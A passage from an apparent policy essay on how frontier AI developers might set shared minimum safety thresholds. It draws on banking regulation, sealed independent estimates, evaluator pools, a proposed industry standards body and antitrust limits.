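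Users tend to loosen strict defaults themselves. Anyone who finds Claude Code's approval requests tiresome can turn them off, but a loose default may bother nobody until something goes wrong. Vendors therefore have a reason to start with strict settings, though people who get too many requests may begin approving them without reading.

A default can also become too loose without anyone changing it. Outside China, almost all the agents in the Index depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes this dependence as a potential systemic choke point. Suppose an update to one of these models raises the rate of wrong payments from one in 1,000 to one in 200. A spending limit that was reasonable before the update could then be too loose at every company whose agent uses that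 model, even if the companies bought their agents from different vendors.

A second agent may not catch the first agent's errors. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex that passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent, which may share the first agent's blind spots if both run on the same model. Staufer and colleagues note that relying on so few models has one advantage, because evaluators can concentrate on testing them. When a developer finds such a fault in a model, a single fix can also cover every product that uses it.

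## Ways to keep thresholds diverse above a common floor

Copying a leader's thresholds suppresses independent judgement, so one mistake can become everyone's. But if developers are left entirely to themselves, a careless one can put pressure on the others to loosen theirs. A common floor, which binds every developer but leaves each free to be stricter, could avoid both problems if it is set high enough and developers keep doing their own tests.

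### Turning different wordings into one floor

Anterola and colleagues define a floor as a minimum trigger for safeguards together with a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. For misuse, they translate the companies' wording into expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One of their examples is a criminal group that breaks into a company's network and demands a ransom. They assume 50,000 such attempts a year without AI, and that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Nine other kinds of attack bring the total to about $68 billion.

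The estimated harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. Letting anyone download it doubles the estimated harm, while selling access only to vetted customers removes most of it. To bring $68 billion below $1 billion, the single-incident figure in California's law, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

The method puts OpenAI's cyber threshold, which depends on what a model can do, on the same scale as Google DeepMind's, which depends on added harm. But Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the inputs are guesses. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten trials. When they instead multiply estimates for each phase of an attack, they get 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion, and they don't resolve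 the difference.

Their proposed cyber floor therefore doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the simulated attack at all, within a fixed computing budget. In ten trials each, GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Mythos Preview six times, so the floor would have covered both. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's better result triggered no requirements.

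The floor also has to specify the number of trials. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten trials and a 79% chance in thirty, so a developer that could choose the number could stay below the floor by running fewer trials.

Anterola and colleagues could not propose a working floor for biology, even though the companies' wording is most alike there. No existing test covers the whole path from idea to attack, leaves room to measure better models and has the support of several independent groups.

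For automated AI research, they propose a floor of progress at five times the trend rate for at least three months. That would yield 12 extra months of progress, the same as Anthropic's threshold of twice the trend rate for a year. They chose the fivefold threshold because a model would reach it later than Anthropic's, so all three leading companies have in effect accepted it. By their calculation, Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the trend rate.

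This floor would prevent a developer from adopting a threshold looser than OpenAI's, but it sets the minimum at the loosest of the three existing thresholds. A developer that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress without reaching the floor. Anthropic has already declared its own threshold met, at an acceleration that METR estimated to be about twofold. Companies could easily agree on this floor because they all accept it already, but it would not make any of them stricter.

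### Whether developers would stop at the floor

Large banks under the Basel rules held well over the 8% capital minimum in 1996, which offers some reassurance. But banks have a reason to keep a margin, since unexpected losses can push them below the minimum. An AI developer has a similar reason only if its test results are uncertain and the penalty for missing the floor is large. The European Union's limits for workplace chemicals are less encouraging, since national limits moved towards them and some may have loosened as a result.

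Whether developers keep testing for themselves matters a great deal. Suppose strict safeguards are the right answer, the floor fails to require them 10% of the time, and each of five developers independently makes the same mistake in its own tests 10% of the time. A developer with both a floor and its own tests follows whichever is stricter.

| Arrangement | At least one developer is too loose | All five are too loose |
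|---|---|---|
| Own tests, no floor | 41% | 0.001% |
| Floor, no own tests | 10% | 10% |
| Floor, and two developers also test | 10% | 0.1% |
| Floor, and all five also test | 4.1% | 0.0001% |

A floor combined with five independent judgements is safer than either alone on both measures. If even one developer simply adopts the floor, the chance that at least one threshold is too loose rises back to 10%. But the combination also produces more false alarms. If the floor and a developer's own tests each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, the developer will add needless safeguards to 19% of them.

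These figures assume that the floor's errors are unrelated to the developers' own, which would be false if developers also used the floor's test for their own assessments. In the simulated network attack, for example, models do better with more computing power, and researchers have found no point at which the improvement levels off. A model that fails every trial within the fixed budget may succeed with ten times as much, and every developer that relied on the official test would miss this. Each developer should therefore run at least one test that uses a different method or a larger budget.

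### Supervised departures from a common rule

Roberta Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that common rules spread a regulator's mistakes. In her account, the Basel risk weights encouraged banks around the world to hold the same mortgage securities, so trouble that might have stayed mostly in the United States became global. She accepts that banks may herd on their own, but thinks the weights influenced which assets they herded into.

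Romano, a law professor at Yale, objects to some common rules but not all. A simple cap on borrowing relative to capital applies regardless of what a bank owns, so it gives banks no reason to buy the same assets. The equivalent for AI would be a floor that sets how much harm a developer must prevent and lets each developer choose its safeguards. If the floor instead required one specific filter for dangerous requests, an attacker who got past it at one developer could get past it at all of them.

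Her 2014 article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, proposes letting countries depart from the Basel rules if their alternatives pass a peer review. The reviewers would then monitor each alternative and disallow it if it increased the risk to the global financial system. Regulators would learn which rules work best, and banks in different countries would have less reason to follow the same strategy. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, complained that the reforms after the 2008 crisis ignored how alike the largest banks had become.

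An AI developer could use such a procedure to replace the floor's official test with its own, if reviewers agreed that the new test was at least as likely to catch a dangerous model. This would suit decisions about what agents are permitted to do, because a developer can tighten those permissions again after bad results. It would be riskier for a model that anyone can download, because the model would already have been widely copied by the time reviewers disallowed the new test.

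If the reviewers are rival developers, they could let one another loosen thresholds, or block a better test because their own models would do badly on it. Romano gives an example of such bargaining from Basel, where the definition of capital included items that featured prominently on the balance sheets of Japanese, American, French and German banks, even though these items absorb losses less reliably than shareholders' money. Reviewers from outside the industry would have less to gain from such deals.

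### The Federal Reserve's secret models

Publishing the evidence behind a limit protects against cascades, but the US Federal Reserve long worried about publishing too much. Every year it estimates how much large banks would lose in an imagined recession, and it uses the results to help set their capital requirements. It used to publish only partial descriptions of its models. In 2017 it explained that banks that knew the full details might rearrange their assets to do well on the test without becoming safer. They might also abandon their own models for the Fed's, which would create a "model monoculture" in which every bank overlooked the same risks.

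The Fed has since moved towards disclosure. Hintze (2026) traces the change to a 2024 lawsuit alleging that the secret models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. On 24 October 2025, the Fed asked for comments on its models and proposed to seek comments on future material changes to them and on each year's imagined recession (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025).

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve published the final scenarios for that year's stress test, which covered 32 banks. Its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the Fed would mostly keep using the 2025 models while it reviewed the comments. The Fed also left the banks' capital buffers unchanged. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that waiting would allow it to "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models", according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026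 round of tests* (2026). The permanent disclosure rules were still open for comment then.

Both of the Fed's positions have merit. Outsiders can find mistakes in a published model, but a bank whose capital requirement depends on that model has a reason to match it even if the bank thinks it is wrong. An AI regulator that based its requirements on its own published model of harm would give developers the same reason to match it. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the model only after developers had filed their own estimates, and by withholding some test questions so that nobody could train an AI system on them.

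We should learn in the next few years whether the Fed's old worry was justified. Large banks also estimate their own losses in a recession. If those estimates move closer to the Fed's after disclosure, and no new evidence explains the change, the banks are probably copying the Fed.

### Estimates made before rivals' are known

Developers could prevent cascades by choosing their thresholds before they see what others chose. Each would give an outside party a sealed submission containing its risk estimate, the evidence for it and the threshold it would choose. The outside party would open all the submissions on the same day.

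If five developers estimate the same risk with independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is 45% of a single developer's. If the other four see the leader's estimate first and each moves halfway towards it, this rises to 63%, the same as for an average of only two and a half independent estimates.

People seem to converge in this way. In an experiment published in 2011 by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions several times. When the students could see other people's answers between rounds, their estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but they did not become more accurate as a group.

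Discussion can still help if it comes after private estimates. Anterola and colleagues recommend a method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first study a question and answer it privately. They then see the group's answers, discuss why any answers differ, and answer again privately. The organisers combine the second answers.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tried this method on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. The combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals. Discussion improved the estimates further, partly because it cleared up ambiguous wording. Such discussion could also help AI developers, who disagree about what counts as a "novice" and which year's tools to compare a model with.

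The reef study could score its participants because the events later took place. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can check estimates of a sophisticated biological attack against real cases, because none has ever happened. Elicitation would show how much experts disagree, but not whether they are right. Experts with the same training may also make the same mistakes, even when they give their estimates privately.

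Sealing also can't hide the leading developers' thresholds, which are already public, so it would help most with new hazards and with the fresh judgements that each new model requires.

### Choosing evaluators and explaining matches

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

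A similar pool of AI evaluators could reduce shared errors. Suppose each evaluator's method misses a given danger 20% of the time. If a single evaluator tests all five developers' models, it misses the danger in all five 20% of the time. If two evaluators with unrelated methods test every model, both miss the danger only 4% of the time. Rotating evaluators from year to year costs less, but the second opinion may come after the developer has replaced the model. Neither arrangement helps much if the evaluators use the same benchmarks.

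Rules can also make copying easier or harder. Senate Bill 53 in effect requires developers to justify departing from industry practice. A regulator could add a requirement that developers justify matching a rival's threshold by stating what evidence led them to it and what result would make them change it.

A company could respond with boilerplate, or publish 1.9 instead of 2 to avoid the question. Sealed estimates would make both harder, because an auditor could ask why the published threshold differed from the company's sealed estimate.

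### A standards body run by developers

Someone has to hold the sealed estimates, manage the pool of evaluators and keep the floor up to date. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that could do some of this. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a mostly industry-funded American body to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

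The companies at first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised the president against the plan. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

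Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported on 28 September that its standards would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

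李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planners were still debating whether the Authority should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some planners doubt it has the resources to keep up. The planners don't expect to include Meta and many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them once their models are capable enough.

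Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough. Other critics fear the Authority will make it harder for open-source developers to compete.

The history of workplace chemical limits lends some support to these criticisms, since employees of chemical companies helped to set the limits for their employers' own products. An industry body could still raise the minimum among its members. But developers that expect its standards to be burdensome have the most reason to stay out, so without legal backing it may not bind the developer with the loosest threshold. Its effect on independent judgement would depend on what it certified. Developers' errors could remain fairly independent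 if it approved several auditors with different methods, but a single official test would make them more correlated.

### What antitrust law allows

Competition law limits how far developers can coordinate. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes cooperation ranging from testing one another's models and sharing incident reports to agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a threshold. American authorities could object to some of these as agreements to restrict output, divide markets, fix prices or exchange commercially sensitive information. Even a small risk of prosecution may deter companies from lawful cooperation. In 2024 the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which might have reassured companies.

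The risk probably depends on what developers agree to do. A joint promise to hold back new models looks most like a restriction of output. A shared method of measuring harm looks less like one because each company remains free to decide what to release and when. Sealed estimates are also safer if companies give them to an independent holder instead of exchanging them directly with rivals, especially if the holder publishes the safety evidence but removes release dates and prices. A floor set by law avoids most of the difficulty because the companies don't have to make an agreement with one another.

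Felstead wants Congress to protect useful cooperation, partly by building on existing law for joint research. Under one such law, companies that notify the government of a joint project face only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, instead of the usual triple damages. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination current law permits.

Antitrust law can protect a developer that wants to be stricter than the rest, which is a good reason not to exempt developers from it altogether. In 1969 the US government accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperative research, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. A safe harbour for AI should therefore exclude any promise not to exceed the common standard.

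### Five developers and one floor

Suppose five developers are about to release similar models, and the hazard is the ransom attack from Anterola and colleagues' calculation. An outside panel gives them all the same two figures, 5,000 extra attempts a year and $4 million of damage per successful attack. Each developer uses its own tests to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, and submits its estimate under seal. The aim is to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, so a developer that expects $4 billion of harm from unrestricted release has to block 75% of attackers' access.

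The median estimate, C's 20%, gives a floor of 75%. Each developer must block at least that much, and more if its own estimate requires it.

| Developer | Estimated chance of success | Added harm without safeguards | Access it would block on its own estimate | Access it must block under the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | $0.8 billion | 0% | 75% |
| B | 8% | $1.6 billion | 38% | 75% |
| C | 20% | $4 billion | 75% | 75% |
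| D | 30% | $6 billion | 83% | 83% |
| E | 60% | $12 billion | 92% | 92% |

Without a floor, attackers could use A's model freely. If A had published first and the others had copied its threshold, attackers could have used all five models freely. Under the scheme, A and B have to do more than their own evidence suggests is necessary, while D and E stay stricter than the minimum.

If E is right, the floor would still be too loose, because attackers who went to A could cause $3 billion of harm a year. The developers therefore examine one another's evidence after the estimates are opened, and submit second estimates. If E's tests persuade C and D, the median rises and so does the floor.

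A developer that wants a looser floor may submit a low estimate. Developer A can't move the median by reporting zero, but if developer C reported 8% instead of 20%, the floor would fall from 75% to 38%. Including estimates from outside evaluators would make the floor harder to lower this way, and auditors could compare each estimate with the test results behind it.

The common figures are the scheme's weak point. If the true number of extra attempts is 20,000, every developer's safeguards will let through four times as much harm as intended, and E's better tests won't reveal it. The panel should review its figures against reported attacks, and developers should be free to use higher figures.

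| Part of the scheme | The same for all five | Left to each developer | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of harm | The formula, number of attempts and damage per success | Tests of the chance of success | Auditors with access to the results |
| Timing | One deadline and one opening date | The evidence and reasons it submits | The independent holder of the estimates |
| Floor | Block at least 75% of attackers' access | Anything stricter, by any effective method | A regulator, if a law gave it the power |
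| Evaluators | A common pool and fund | Additional evaluators | A standards body, through certification |
| Departures | Review by outsiders | A substitute test that protects at least as well | The reviewers, if the regulator backs them |

No authority can yet enforce a shared floor of this kind. Senate Bill 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so California could enforce the floor indirectly if all five developers wrote it into theirs, though any of them could later remove it. Anterola and colleagues think a binding version is more likely to come through the EU's code of practice or a successor to the Californian law. Until then, large customers and insurers could put some commercial pressure on A and B by refusing to deal with developers that don't meet the floor.

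None of this would apply to a sixth developer that operates outside those jurisdictions and lets anyone download its model. If that model were as capable as the other five, attackers could use it instead. The five developers could still give defenders early access to their models, so that defenders have time to fix flaws before the sixth developer catches up.
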